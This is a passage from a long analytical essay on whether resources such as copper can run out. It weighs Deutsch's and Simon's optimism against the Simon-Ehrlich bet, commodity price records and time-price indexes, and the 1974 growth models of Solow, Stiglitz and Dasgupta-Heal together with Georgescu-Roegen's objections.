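Deutsch's defenders reply that explaining is a general skill, and that people can add memory and speed with paper and computers. They also argue that a part of reality nobody could understand would affect the parts people do understand, so the ignorance would spread to everything. This second argument is weaker, because people can predict a good deal about things whose causes they do not know. Deutsch and Rees still disagree on a substantive question, so the principle is more than a tautology.

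The claim is still very hard to test. Suppose engineers tried for a thousand years to do something that no known law forbids, and failed. A defender could say that they still lacked the right knowledge, or that an undiscovered law forbids it. Percival describes the same two replies from someone who believes that every event has a cause. If an event seems to have none, the believer can say that nobody has looked hard enough for the cause, or that nobody has yet thought of the law connecting the cause to the event.

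Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* for *Physics Today*, identifies the premise the argument depends on, that all regularities in nature have explanations. This premise has the same form as Percival's claim about scarcity, since it sets no limit on how long people may have to look for an explanation.

Someone could also accept Deutsch's principle and still reject the finite-stock claim. If the laws of physics set a minimum amount of copper for each unit of current, then they forbid unlimited service from 100 tonnes of copper, which is consistent with the principle. Deutsch himself holds in *Constructor Theory* that no finite thing can be an unlimited source of energy.

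The cosmic claim is easier to refute than the principle, because it concerns what the laws of nature are. The blog post *Realism and infinity* applies Deutsch's own view that all theories are fallible to his confidence in endless progress. If physicists confirmed that protons eventually decay, endless computation, and therefore endless learning, might be impossible in any universe. The principle would survive, since proton decay would itself be a law of nature, but the cosmic claim might not.

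### Turning "hard to vary" on the claim

Deutsch thinks a theory must be more than testable to be good. Anyone could test the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, but nobody should bother, because nothing explains why grass would work or why the dose should be one kilogram and not two. He says a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary, meaning that if its details were changed, it would no longer account for those observations.

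Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, lists three marks of a bad explanation: it seems not to account for what it should explain, it seems to conflict with other good explanations, or someone could easily adapt it to account for anything.

The bare claim that knowledge will always make up for scarcity cannot be tested against prices, because a defender can reconcile it with any price. It is also easy to vary, since it would fit every price equally well if "providence" replaced "knowledge".

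Simon's account of how this happens does better because each part has a distinct role in the explanation. It explains why firms facing expensive copper pay engineers to use less of it, which providence does not. If the price of copper doubled and stayed high, and nobody looked for a substitute, that would count against the account. But the word "always" is still easy to vary, because the account would explain the past just as well if it were changed to "usually", "until 2200" or "for everything except phosphorus".

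Deutsch's principle is harder to vary. If someone adds an exception for tasks above a certain level of complexity, then on Deutsch's argument that limit would itself be a law of nature or follow from one, so the principle would already allow the exception. A defender can take this as a sign that the principle is good, but a critic can reply that a principle able to accommodate any exception has the third fault on Deutsch's own list.

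Some critics fault the standard itself. In *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, a blogger argues that "hard to vary" means only that the judge cannot see how to change an explanation without breaking it, which is a fact about the judge's imagination. The blogger also says that Deutsch gives no procedure for settling disagreements between judges.

Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, argues that Deutsch's definitions are circular. His example is Everettian quantum theory, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Deutsch argues that a theory predicting only that everything possible happens would not explain why observers saw one particular result. Bradley asks why not, since the theory implied that this result would happen. Deutsch answers that the theory does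 not "account for" the result, but he does not say how accounting for a result differs from explaining it.

The same dispute could arise over copper. Simon's theory predicts that the price will rise during a shortage and fall later. If the price doubles, a defender can say that the theory explains it, and a critic can say that a theory allowing both a rise and a fall explains neither. Calling the theory hard to vary does not settle the dispute, but specifying how long the rise may last would.

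Hall, the podcaster who explains Deutsch's ideas, replied to the blogger in online comments that scientific explanations should be falsifiable, but that it is a mistake to demand this of philosophy, and that the rule requiring falsifiability is not itself falsifiable. The blogger answers that rules of method are justified by their good results, and that a claim about what physical systems can do is a prediction, even if its defenders call it philosophy. Hall's defence is reasonable for Deutsch's principle, which concerns what laws of nature are like in general. It does not apply to the claim that copper supplies will keep growing, which is about mines and markets.

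In his 2016 article, Deutsch says that nobody may protect a theory by simply declaring that an apparent flaw is not a flaw. Whoever denies the flaw must offer a further theory that others can criticise. A defender who says that the knowledge about copper is on its way should therefore say what is delaying it, such as slow permits or a cut in research budgets, so that others can check.

The article is also awkward for Simon, who relied heavily on past prices. In Deutsch's view, results that agree with a theory do not support it, and they matter only when they create a problem for a rival theory. Percival takes a similar view because any past record is compatible with endlessly many futures. Before 2000, someone born in the twentieth century had only seen years beginning with 19, but would have been foolish to expect that to continue. Barnum thinks it is "deeply problematic" to deny that evidence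 can make a general law more probable, and many scientists would agree. Both sides can still agree that prices are most informative when rival theories have made different predictions in advance.

### What the substitutes cost

In his review, Daly asked whether Simon's endless substitutes would come at falling, constant, rising or infinite cost. The claim that there is always a substitute is true in all four cases, even though they are very different. Suppose a power company has to replace its cable metal ten times, and the first cable costs $100. If each new cable is 10 percent cheaper than the last, the final one costs about $35. If the cost is constant, the final one still costs $100, and if each is 10 percent more expensive, it costs about $259. If the cost is infinite, a substitute exists only in principle.

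The cost also has to be compared with people's incomes. If wages rise 20 percent between replacements, the cable that costs 10 percent more each time still takes fewer hours of work to buy.

Simon claimed that people find cheaper substitutes over time. Percival's formula implies the same, because the invention must more than make up for the shortage. Neither specifies when this will happen. Deutsch's principle does not predict whether substitutes will be cheaper, since a change can be achievable at any cost.

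*Constructor Theory*, however, suggests how to ask for what is missing. Deutsch says a task's description must include everything that goes in and everything that unavoidably comes out, including the energy source and the waste. To qualify, "Turn the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models" would have to refer to a structure of that kind and include the energy source and the waste. "Replace copper" is likewise incomplete because it omits the substitute, the energy required, and the waste produced.

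### Four ways to say that copper will not run out

Each version in the table adds something to the claim that copper will not run out, and the last combines two conditions. The dates and limits are illustrations.

| What it adds | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Refineries will still sell copper in 2050. | No refinery sells any copper in 2050. |
| A price ceiling | Through 2050, copper's average price over any five years will stay below twice its 2025 price, after inflation. | One five-year average at or above the ceiling. |
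| A service | In 2050, carrying a unit of electricity to a home will cost no more than in 2025, after inflation, whatever metal the cables use. | A higher cost in 2050. |
| A limit on damage | The service claim holds, and producing all cable metals puts no more toxic metal into rivers in 2050 than in 2025. | A higher cost, or a larger release into rivers. |

The first version is testable and almost certainly true, but it is so weak that it would hold even if copper cost a million dollars a tonne and only hospitals could afford it.

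The price ceiling answers Daly's question. Averaging over five years keeps a strike or a short war from deciding the result, though a long recession could still hold the price down and make the claim look better supported than it is. The price can also exceed the ceiling without making anyone much worse off. If power companies had already switched to aluminium, a tripling of the copper price would refute the second version but leave most electricity customers unaffected.

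The third version is closest to what Simon meant, because it concerns what people want copper for. It also commits him to one service, so if carrying electricity became more expensive, he could not cite cheaper telephone calls as evidence for his claim. But that cost includes wages and interest as well as metal. A tester would need to know which had risen before blaming a shortage of materials.

The fourth version includes the other metals because a switch from copper to aluminium moves some of the damage to aluminium producers. The measure of damage also needs to be fixed beforehand. Daly objected that Simon used life expectancy as his index of pollution. Factories could then release more poison every year without the index getting worse, as long as medicine improved faster. McDonagh replies that pollution matters less if progress outweighs it, and that British cities are much cleaner than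 they were in the 1950s. He may be right about people's health overall, but his reply would not satisfy someone living downstream of a mine who wants to know what is in the river.

Even if one of these versions held until 2050, that would not show it will hold forever. If it failed, its defender could move the date to 2070, and a pessimist whose forecast failed could do the same. The test is useful only if both sides agree in advance on the date, the measure and the result that would count against them. Simon accepted such terms in his bet with Ehrlich.

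## What prices and bets show

Simon and Ehrlich bet on prices because Simon held that the economic scarcity of a resource "is defined by its price". Prices are also the main evidence for the weakest step in Simon's argument, that a shortage eventually leaves people with a cheaper supply than before.

### Why economists read scarcity from prices

The price of copper depends on how much ore people have found, what it costs to dig, how many buyers want it and what could replace it. If power companies can switch to aluminium, they won't pay much more for copper than the switch would cost them. The price therefore reflects a substitute that a geologist's tally of copper leaves out.

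Expectations also affect prices. A mine owner who expects copper to double in price within five years will do better by leaving ore in the ground and selling it later. If many owners do this, the price rises now, before any shortage.

Economists usually compare real prices, which are adjusted for inflation and so measure how expensive something is relative to everything else people buy. If the price of copper rises by 30 percent while prices in general rise by 50 percent, copper's real price has fallen by about 13 percent.

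Barnett and Morse applied this approach to the United States in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), the study that changed Simon's mind about population. They measured the cost of extracting each unit of a resource and its price relative to other goods from 1870 to 1957. As Kirchner (2025) notes in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, the country changed from an agricultural to an industrial economy in that time. Even so, Barnett and Morse found that most resources had become less scarce.

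The important exception was timber, whose price rose. Trees, unlike ore, grow back, so if prices simply followed the size of the physical stock, minerals should have become more expensive and timber should have had the better chance of staying cheap. If price is the measure of scarcity, timber became scarcer over those 87 years.

Extraction cost covers only the ore that miners are digging now, so it can keep falling until the last rich deposit is gone. Price can in principle give an earlier warning, because owners who expect scarcity can hold ore back and so raise the price. Daly's review, which McDonagh reprints, cites a later volume from the research institute Resources for the Future, *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, as evidence of a serious debate about the right measure. McDonagh denies that such a debate exists.

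### Ehrlich's five metals

Simon had offered to bet anyone, up to a total of $10,000, that the real price of any raw material would not rise. Ehrlich accepted in 1980, together with John Harte and John Holdren, two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980, for a total of $1,000.

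If the same quantities cost more than $1,000, adjusted for inflation, on 29 September 1990, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him. Whaples (2023), in *Julian Simon*, points out that Simon took almost all the financial risk. He could win at most $1,000, because prices cannot fall below zero, but his losses had no limit.

Over the ten years, the world's population grew from 4.4 billion to 5.3 billion, but the basket's price barely changed, ending at $1,003.93. General inflation was 57.4 percent, so the metals would have cost $1,574 if they had only kept pace with other goods. The actual price was about 36 percent lower. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, signed by his wife Anne. That sum matches the 58 percent inflation rate Whaples gives, since $1,580 minus $1,003.93 is $576.07.

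Accounts of the bet often give a larger fall. Dividing the cheque by the original $1,000 gives 57.6 percent, but this compares 1990 dollars with 1980 dollars. Reason's *Earth Is Nearly 520 Percent More Abundant Now Than in 1980* puts the fall at more than 50 percent, which is also too high for real prices. Another common mistake is to say that all five metals became cheaper even before adjusting for inflation. If they had, the basket would have cost less than $1,000 in 1990.

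Simon won clearly, but part of the fall in prices had little to do with invention. According to Whaples, copper was abnormally expensive when the bet began because of strikes in Chile and political disruption in Zaire and Zimbabwe. He thinks Ehrlich deserved to lose for not checking this. That may be fair, but the high starting price weakens the bet as evidence for Simon's theory, because copper would have become cheaper once the mines were working normally, even without new discoveries.

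### How often Simon would have won

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, reran the bet for every possible starting year between 1900 and 2008, putting equal sums into the same five metals and comparing the basket's real price ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent, and 59.5 percent of the 84 bets lasting 25 years. The decade Simon and Ehrlich actually chose was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 was the best.

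Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as an investment in which Simon gained if metal prices fell and Ehrlich gained if they rose, and ran many simulations of changes in resource prices. The blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) quotes their estimate that Simon would win 37 percent of the time and Ehrlich 63 percent. Ehrlich would still have lost in the 1980s with a wider choice of materials, though he might have paid a few hundred dollars less.

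An equal-dollar basket favours whoever bets on a rise, so these figures don't mean that most materials became scarcer in most decades. Suppose one of the five metals triples in price and the other four each fall by 40 percent. The first $200 becomes $600 and the other $800 becomes $480, so the basket rises from $1,000 to $1,080 and Ehrlich wins, although four of the five metals became much cheaper.

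Ehrlich can also win most ten-year bets in a century when the price falls overall. If a price rises by 40 percent in six decades and falls by 45 percent in the other four, he wins six bets out of ten and gains 6 percent on average, but the price ends the century about 31 percent lower than it started. This helps explain why Kiel and colleagues found that Ehrlich usually won, while an earlier study they cite, by McClintick and Emmett, found that Simon would have won a single bet covering the whole twentieth century.

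The 99 bets also overlap heavily. A bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1951 to 1961, and the whole record covers only about ten separate decades. Ehrlich's success rate of about 60 percent shows that nobody could count on prices falling within ten years, but with so few independent trials it doesn't establish that the odds favour him. The results for 25-year bets pose a problem for Percival's proposal that inventions will more than make up for any increase in scarcity within twenty years.

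The bet was weak evidence. Suppose someone thought Simon had a 60 percent chance of winning if his theory was right and a 30 percent chance if Ehrlich's was. If they began by thinking the two theories equally likely, his win should make them about 67 percent confident in Simon's theory. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* notes that Simon always admitted he could lose. If he had lost, he could fairly have said that one decade proved little, and that is equally true of his win.

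### Time prices

Tupy and the economist Gale Pooley think these comparisons use the wrong kind of price. In an essay for Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online debate forum, they argue that what matters is how long a buyer must work to afford something. They call this its time price and calculate it by dividing the money price by hourly income.

In their example, an item costs $1 and a worker earns $10 an hour, so the worker must work six minutes to buy it. Later the item costs $1.10 and the worker earns $12 an hour, so buying it takes five and a half minutes of work. The money price has risen by 10 percent, but the time price has fallen by about 8 percent because pay rose faster. The method needs no inflation figure because the price and the pay are both in the same year's money.

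Tupy and Pooley recalculated the bet in time prices, using world output per hour worked as the measure of hourly income. The basket's time price fell by almost 40 percent between the two September dates, slightly more than its real price. It fell by 54.8 percent when they compared average prices for 1980 and 1990 instead, so the size of Simon's victory depended a good deal on the day the bet began. By 2018 the time price was 57.3 percent below its 1980 level, which means most of the 38-year fall came in the first ten years.

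*Luck or insight*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, uses the same measure to respond to the reruns. The amount of the five metals an hour's work could buy grew by an average of 1.75 percent a year after 1900, through two world wars and a depression.

The time price of copper, meaning the hours of work needed to buy it, falls if copper becomes cheaper relative to other goods, but also if workers are better paid. If the real price of copper stays the same for forty years while real pay doubles, the time price halves, even though copper is no cheaper relative to other goods. Workers are better off, and can buy twice as much of everything else whose real price held steady.

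Time prices therefore measure affordability well. They are a poorer test of whether knowledge about copper has more than offset its depletion, because better software or faster lorries can raise pay enough to hide a rising cost of mining. A supporter of time prices can answer that people who can afford more copper than their parents could are not short of it. That is a reasonable use of "short", but it means that the time price of copper can fall even as copper becomes harder to produce than almost anything else.

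### The Simon Abundance Index

Human Progress publishes an index, named after Simon, that combines time prices with population. Its latest edition, *Simon Abundance Index* (2026), covers 50 basic commodities from 1980 to 2025. Their time prices fell by 70.9 percent on average, so an hour's work bought 3.44 times as much of them in 2025 as in 1980.

The index multiplies this figure, 3.44, by the growth in world population from 4.44 billion to 8.21 billion, a factor of 1.85. The product is 6.364, and since the index starts at 100, it stood at 636.4 in 2025. All 50 commodities had lower time prices than in 1980. From 2024 to 2025, time prices fell for 27 of them, most of all for oranges, and rose for 23, most of all for coconut oil.

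Because population is a multiplier, the index would have risen to 185 even if an hour's work had bought the same amount in 2025 as in 1980. It would have stayed at 100 if an hour's work had bought 46 percent less. The index can therefore rise while the typical person can afford fewer materials. Human Progress confuses its two measures when it concludes that the world is more than six times better supplied "per capita", since the figure per person is 3.44.

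Rising pay accounts for much of that 3.44. According to Reason's *Resources Are Almost 5 Times as Abundant as They Were in 1980*, the first edition of the index found that the real prices of the 50 commodities fell by an average of 36.3 percent between 1980 and 2017. That fall alone would let people buy about 1.6 times as much with the same real income.

The index also approximates income, using output per hour in place of wages. In a statement reprinted by Hawaii Free Press, its compilers acknowledge that the two differ, but say that a global hourly wage is hard to calculate and that only the rate of change matters. This works if wages grow as fast as output, so the index cannot show which workers gained.

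The index has not risen steadily either. It peaked at 700.8 in 2020 and was still about 9 percent lower in 2025. Because the population grew over those years, the amount an hour's work could buy was even further below its peak.

### Real prices since 1900

The economist David Jacks compiled a much longer record in *From Boom to Bust* (2013), with prices for 40 commodities, mostly from 1850 onward, adjusted for American consumer inflation. To combine them into an index, he had to weight each commodity. Equal weights would have counted rye, with $5.6 billion of production in 2011, as much as petroleum, with $3.2 trillion. Weighting by the value of production in 2011 would have favoured commodities that had become expensive by then. As a compromise, he used the value of production in 1975.

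The choice of weights has a large effect on the result. An early version of the paper used the 2011 weights and found a rise of 252 percent since 1900, according to the mining news report *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end*. With the 1975 weights, an update covering 42 commodities to 2023 gives a rise of 41 percent. Jacks (2024) also puts the rise at 47 percent since 1950 and 16 percent since 1975.

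| Goods and measure | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five metals, real price | 1980–1990 | down 36% | Whaples |
| Five metals, time price | 1980–2018 | down 57% | Cato Unbound |
| 50 commodities, time price | 1980–2025 | down 71% | Human Progress |
| 42 commodities, real price | 1975–2023 | up 16% | Jacks |
| 42 commodities, real price | 1950–2023 | up 47% | Jacks |
| 42 commodities, real price | 1900–2023 | up 41% | Jacks |

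The rows of the table are compatible. If the real price of a good rises by 47 percent while real pay triples, its time price falls by about half. The starting year also matters, because commodity prices were high in the 1970s and low in the 1990s. Kirchner used Jacks's data to compare 1980 with 2024 and found that the 42-commodity index was lower in 2024. Of the metals in the bet, only copper and chromium were more expensive in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, excluding tungsten, whose series ends in 2019.

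Jacks tries to avoid this dependence on particular years by splitting each price series into a trend lasting more than 70 years, cycles lasting 20 to 70 years, and shorter movements. This reduces the problem but can't remove it, because an index that begins in 1900 is too short to contain two full 70-year movements. The slow rise could therefore be part of a very long cycle rather than a trend.

Energy and precious metals have become more expensive over the long run, while grains and crops such as cotton have become cheaper. Among other metals and minerals, aluminium, iron ore, lead and zinc have become cheaper since 1900, but copper has become more expensive since 1950. Jacks thinks earlier economists found a general decline partly because they relied too heavily on farm goods. One well-known study that found real prices falling by about 1 percent a year covered only metals and soft commodities,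 not energy.

His cycles fit the middle of Simon's theory well. When a large country industrialises and its cities grow, demand exceeds the capacity of mines and oilfields, and prices can stay high for decades. The high prices prompt exploration and new technology, then fall back to their trend or below it. The latest cycle began in 1996, when China was industrialising, and peaked in 2010. By 2023 prices were near their trough.

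Prices give less support to the last step of Simon's theory, that each shortage leaves people with a cheaper supply than before. If that were so, the price trend would fall from one cycle to the next. It has done so for grains, but for the index as a whole it has risen by about half a percent a year since 1950. Kirchner considers this rise modest enough to fit Simon's optimism better than Ehrlich's pessimism. He is right that it is far less than Ehrlich expected, but Simon's theory predicts a fall.

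### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Recent prices show how little a year or two of data can settle. In October 2025, the World Bank's *Inflationary Pressures Ease, But Geopolitical Tensions Cloud Outlook* (2025) forecast that commodity prices would fall by 7 percent in both 2025 and 2026, to their lowest level in six years, because of weak growth and a surplus of oil. But the bank's metals index rose by 6 percent in October alone, which the bank's *Metal prices poised to strengthen further* attributed to steady demand and worries about supply, particularly of copper.

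The International Monetary Fund's index of all commodities rose 7 percent, before adjusting for inflation, between October 2025 and January 2026 (FRED, *Global Price Index of All Commodities*, 2026). Lewthwaite's investor commentary *National Interests + Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that year's war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow sea passage for much of the world's traded oil. Such a closure makes oil harder to buy without changing how much is in the ground or what engineers know.

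Gold's price also moved far from the bank's forecast. It averaged $2,388 an ounce in 2024 and $3,442 in 2025. The World Bank's *CMO April 2026 Forecasts* (2026) put the 2026 average at $4,700, $1,125 more than the bank had expected six months earlier. People keep most of the gold they mine, so the total above ground kept growing, but the price almost doubled because people wanted to hold gold.

### Beliefs, damage and a single period of history

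In his reply to Tupy and Pooley on Cato Unbound, the Barcelona environmental researcher Giorgos Kallis accepts that Ehrlich was wrong about looming shortages. He also passes on an objection from his teacher, the economist Richard Norgaard, that commodity prices reflect investors' beliefs more than physical scarcity.

Mine owners hold ore back, raising today's price, only if they expect a shortage. If they all wrongly believe that copper is plentiful, they will sell now and the price will be low, just as it would be if copper really were plentiful. An economist who takes the low price as proof of plenty is assuming that the owners are well informed, which is part of what the price was supposed to show.

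One reply is that owners and traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have good reason to find out. Daly anticipated this in his review. He thought heavy betting on cheap resources might show only that speculators care about the short run, or that "there is a sucker born every minute". In his view, betting on a claim shows how strongly someone believes it, not whether it is true.

The long price record is a better reply. If the owners of 1900 had badly overestimated the world's copper, its price would have risen steeply over the following century as their mistake came to light. The prices of most materials did not rise this way, so the owners' optimism was roughly justified. We cannot check today's owners in the same way until the end of this century.

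Kallis's other objection is that prices leave out costs that buyers don't pay. If a mine poisons a river and its owner doesn't compensate the people downstream, the metal is cheaper than it would otherwise be, so it appears more abundant in an index based on price. Low prices can also reflect weak labour laws or military power. Simon's supporters can answer that they never meant price to measure pollution, but the omission still limits what they can infer from price. If a government began charging for the damage, the price would rise without any change in the ore.

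The second bet that Ehrlich proposed shows the same divide, because some of the trends in it have no market price. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each trend in a list. According to *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, the list included a warmer world in 2002–2004 than in 1992–1994, and more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air in 2004 than in 1994.

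The blog post *Truth Serum* explains that Simon refused because he thought the list did not really concern human well-being, and that he had a standing offer to bet on any trend that did. His refusal was consistent with what he had always claimed, which was that people's lives would improve, not that every physical quantity would. But it left the two men without a test they both accepted. Kirchner reports that a recent scoring of the list gave mixed results, while Simon's preferred measures of welfare improved considerably.

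Daly argues that the price data cover only a bonanza period in mining, and McDonagh asks in reply why anyone should believe in such periods at all. Tupy quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked why people who had seen only improvement should expect deterioration. Kallis jokes that trusting climate policy because Simon won his bet is like asking someone who predicted the 1985 basketball champions to name the winner of the 2024 election.

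A past fall in price cannot rule out a later rise, which answers Macaulay's question. Suppose better technology cuts the cost of mining by 2 percent a year while digging poorer ore adds 1 percent, so the price falls by about 1 percent a year. If the ore then worsens faster and adds 3 percent a year, the price begins to rise even though technology is improving as quickly as before. Until then, the price record looks the same as it would if the ore were never going to worsen faster. This example does not show that such a rise is coming.

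### How far ahead prices can inform anyone

Prices are the best single kind of evidence on the near-term claim, and they support a modest version of it. Since 1900 the world's population and industry have grown greatly without making raw materials prohibitively expensive, and an hour's pay has generally bought more of them. But the full claim implies that real prices will stay level or fall, which fits the record for grains much better than the record for energy, or for copper since 1950. A planner choosing materials for the next twenty years can expect high prices to bring new supply eventually, but cannot count on it arriving in that time.

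No price can test the other two claims, because interest makes money due in the distant future worth very little today. Suppose everyone knew that a tonne of copper would sell for $1 million in twenty years. An investor who could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere would pay about $377,000 today for the right to that tonne. If the sale were two hundred years away, the same investor would pay about $58. So even if everyone knew whether copper would run desperately short in the 2220s or last forever, today's price would be almost the same in either case.

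The finite-stock claim also concerns how much service people can get from each tonne, and a price per tonne doesn't show whether that service has a limit. The cosmic claim concerns matter on other planets and between the galaxies, which has no price because nobody owns or trades it.

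## What growth models show

Economists study the finite-stock claim with growth models, equations that relate an economy's output to the labour, machinery and materials it uses. These models can show what would have to be true for a fixed stock to support people for ever, but not how much service people will eventually get from a tonne of copper.

### A stock that never runs out

Suppose a country has 100 tonnes of copper. It uses 2 tonnes in the first year and 2 percent less in each later year, so its total use never quite reaches 100 tonnes. If engineers also raise the service each tonne provides by 3 percent a year, total annual service grows by about 0.9 percent a year forever, because 0.98 × 1.03 is 1.0094. After a century the country would use 265 kilograms of copper a year, but each tonne would provide about 19 times as much service as at the start, so annual service would be two and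 a half times its starting level.

By Baumol and Blackman's reasoning about their Texas oilfield, the country's effective stock rises from 100 to almost 101 in the first year, because 98 tonnes remain and each can give 3 percent more service. They conclude that a resource need never run out, but add that nobody knows whether technology can keep raising the service without limit.

Even a 3 percent annual improvement in the service each tonne of copper provides would become extreme if it continued. After a thousand years, each tonne would provide almost 7 trillion times as much service as at the start, and the whole country would use about 3.4 milligrams of copper a year.

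Now suppose the service from a tonne can never exceed 20 times its starting level. Engineers reach that ceiling after about 102 years, and annual service then falls by 2 percent a year along with the copper. If one unit is the service a tonne gives in the first year, the total for all time is just under 600 units. A ceiling ten times higher would delay the peak by only about 78 years and raise the total to about 1,460 units. With the lower ceiling, the country could get closer to the theoretical maximum of 2,000 units by leaving most of its copper in the ground until engineers reached the ceiling, but everyone alive before then would have less.

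### Three models from 1974

The economist Robert Solow took up the subject after being, in his words, "suckered into reading *The Limits to Growth*". In 1974 the *Review of Economic Studies* published his model in the same issue as models by Joseph Stiglitz and by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal. Couix's *Natural resources in the theory of production* (2019) reconstructs Solow's and Stiglitz's models and the long argument that followed.

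Solow used a production function, a formula for output, of a kind that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

*Q* = *K*ᵃ × *R*ᵇ × *L*ᶜ, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*Q* is output, *K* is capital (machinery and buildings), *R* is the amount of the resource people use each year, and *L* is labour. Suppose *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.05. Halving the use of copper then cuts output by only about 3 percent, and the country can make up the loss with 15 percent more machinery. With four times the machinery, it can produce the same output with a thousandth of the copper. Output is zero without any copper, but output per tonne has no upper limit.

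Solow proved that a constant population can consume the same amount for ever if and only if *a* is greater than *b*. Suppose, for simplicity, that the country adds the same amount of machinery every year, so that it has 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. If *a* is five times *b*, doubling the machinery cuts the copper needed for the same output to 1/32, and tripling it cuts the copper to 1/243. Total use over all years is then 1 + 1/32 + 1/243 and so on, which stays below 1.04 times the first year's use. If *a* and *b* were equal, total use would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which eventually exceeds any stock.

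But machines wear out. If the country spends 20 units of output a year on new machines and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year, it can never have more than 400 units of machinery, because at that point 20 units wear out a year. Copper use then stops falling, so the copper runs out. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) found that steady decay of capital works strongly against Solow's result.

Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, named three forces that can offset a limited resource: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital, and the advantages of producing on a larger scale. He multiplied Solow's formula by a term for technical progress:

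*Q* = *e*ᵍᵗ × *K*ᵃ × *R*ᵇ × *L*ᶜ

In this model, technology raises output at a rate *g* each year, even if nothing else changes. If population grows at a rate *n*, consumption per person can stay constant as long as *n* is less than *g*/*b*. With *b* at 0.05 and population growing by 1 percent a year, technology needs to add only slightly more than 0.05 percent a year to output. This small gain is enough because the exponent *b* stays at 0.05 however scarce copper becomes.

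Dasgupta and Heal let the ease of replacing the resource vary. With labour left out, one form of their production function is:

*Q*ʳ = *a* × *K*ʳ + *b* × *R*ʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/*s*

The letter *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch between inputs when relative prices change. If copper becomes 1 percent more expensive compared with machinery, and firms respond by using 1 percent less copper per machine, *s* is 1. As *s* approaches 1, this formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas formula. If *s* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.05, the country can never get more than 20 units of output from a unit of copper, even with infinite machinery, which is the ceiling in the 100-tonne example.

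The table gives the result for each value of *s* when technology does not improve.

| Elasticity of substitution | Role of the resource | Can consumption stay constant for ever? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | People can produce without it. | Yes |
| Exactly 1 | People always need some, but output per tonne has no ceiling. | Yes, if *a* is greater than *b* and machines do not wear out |
| Below 1 | People always need some, and output per tonne has a ceiling. | No |

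Even where steady consumption is possible, people might not choose it. Dasgupta and Heal looked for the path with the greatest total well-being, giving future well-being less weight than present well-being. Without technical progress, consumption on that path eventually dwindles. Stiglitz found in a similar model that consumption per person keeps growing only if *g*/*b* exceeds the rate at which society discounts the future.

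### Where the crucial number comes from

As Couix quotes him, Solow reasoned that resources would add nothing new to the theory if people could produce without them. If output per unit of the resource had an upper limit, the only consumption that could last for ever would be zero. He therefore chose the case in between, where resources are essential but output per unit has no limit, as the "interesting" one. He did not measure whether such a limit exists.

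Solow and Stiglitz cited estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin, which put the elasticity above 1. But such estimates come from periods when resources were plentiful. In his chapter of Smith's *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), Stiglitz accepted that the relevant elasticity is the one that holds as use of the resource falls towards zero. Replacing copper might be easy now and become very hard once engineers have made the simple changes, or it might be hard now and become easy when scarcity prompts a completely different technology.

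The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had taught Daly, commented on Stiglitz's chapter in the same volume. He compared someone who draws conclusions from a century of abundant minerals to a doctor who watches one person until thirty and concludes that they will never develop hardened arteries. Nobody can observe how other civilisations age on planets like this one.

Stiglitz thought the pessimists should have to show that substitution was difficult. Georgescu-Roegen replied that this would be fair only if the optimists had already shown that it was easy. Neither side could prove its case with past data, so the models derived the finite-stock claim from an assumption about *s* or *g* that already contained it. The models are still useful for identifying which assumption a person has to defend.

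### Can machines replace the material they work on?

Georgescu-Roegen's more basic objection was that Solow had performed a "conjuring trick". In Solow's model, more machinery can always make up for less copper, but real workers and machines turn materials into products and cannot create the materials they work on. If a table contains 20 kilograms of wood and the carpenter wastes another 5, a perfect saw can reduce the wood needed from 25 kilograms to 20 but no further.

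Georgescu-Roegen also argued that building endless machinery would itself use up the resource. Couix points out that Solow's model already accounts for this, because its machines are made from output that was produced with the resource. The carpentry argument is stronger, but it applies only as long as people want the same table, and someone might design a lighter one or stop wanting a table. Georgescu-Roegen accepted that a new design can sometimes give the same service with less matter or energy, but answered that this too must have a limit, unless people believe the economy is heading for "an earthly Garden of Eden". Couix considers this general limit the real basis of his case. It is also the ceiling on service per tonne, which Georgescu-Roegen asserted on physical grounds without calculating it.

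Daly revived the objection in 1997 in an issue of *Ecological Economics* in memory of Georgescu-Roegen. He compared Solow's formula to a recipe that needs some flour, sugar and eggs, but lets the cook make a cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. The journal invited Solow and Stiglitz to answer. Its editor wrote that their replies seemed to raise more questions than they settled, so he asked other economists to join in (Costanza 1997, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*).

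Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that output means the value of the services people get, not physical quantities. Like Tupy and Deutsch, he pointed to drinks cans that need less aluminium. Statistical calculations that once took pounds of machinery now take a calculator weighing a few ounces. More precise machines, made from plentiful materials, can also reduce the waste of scarce ones.

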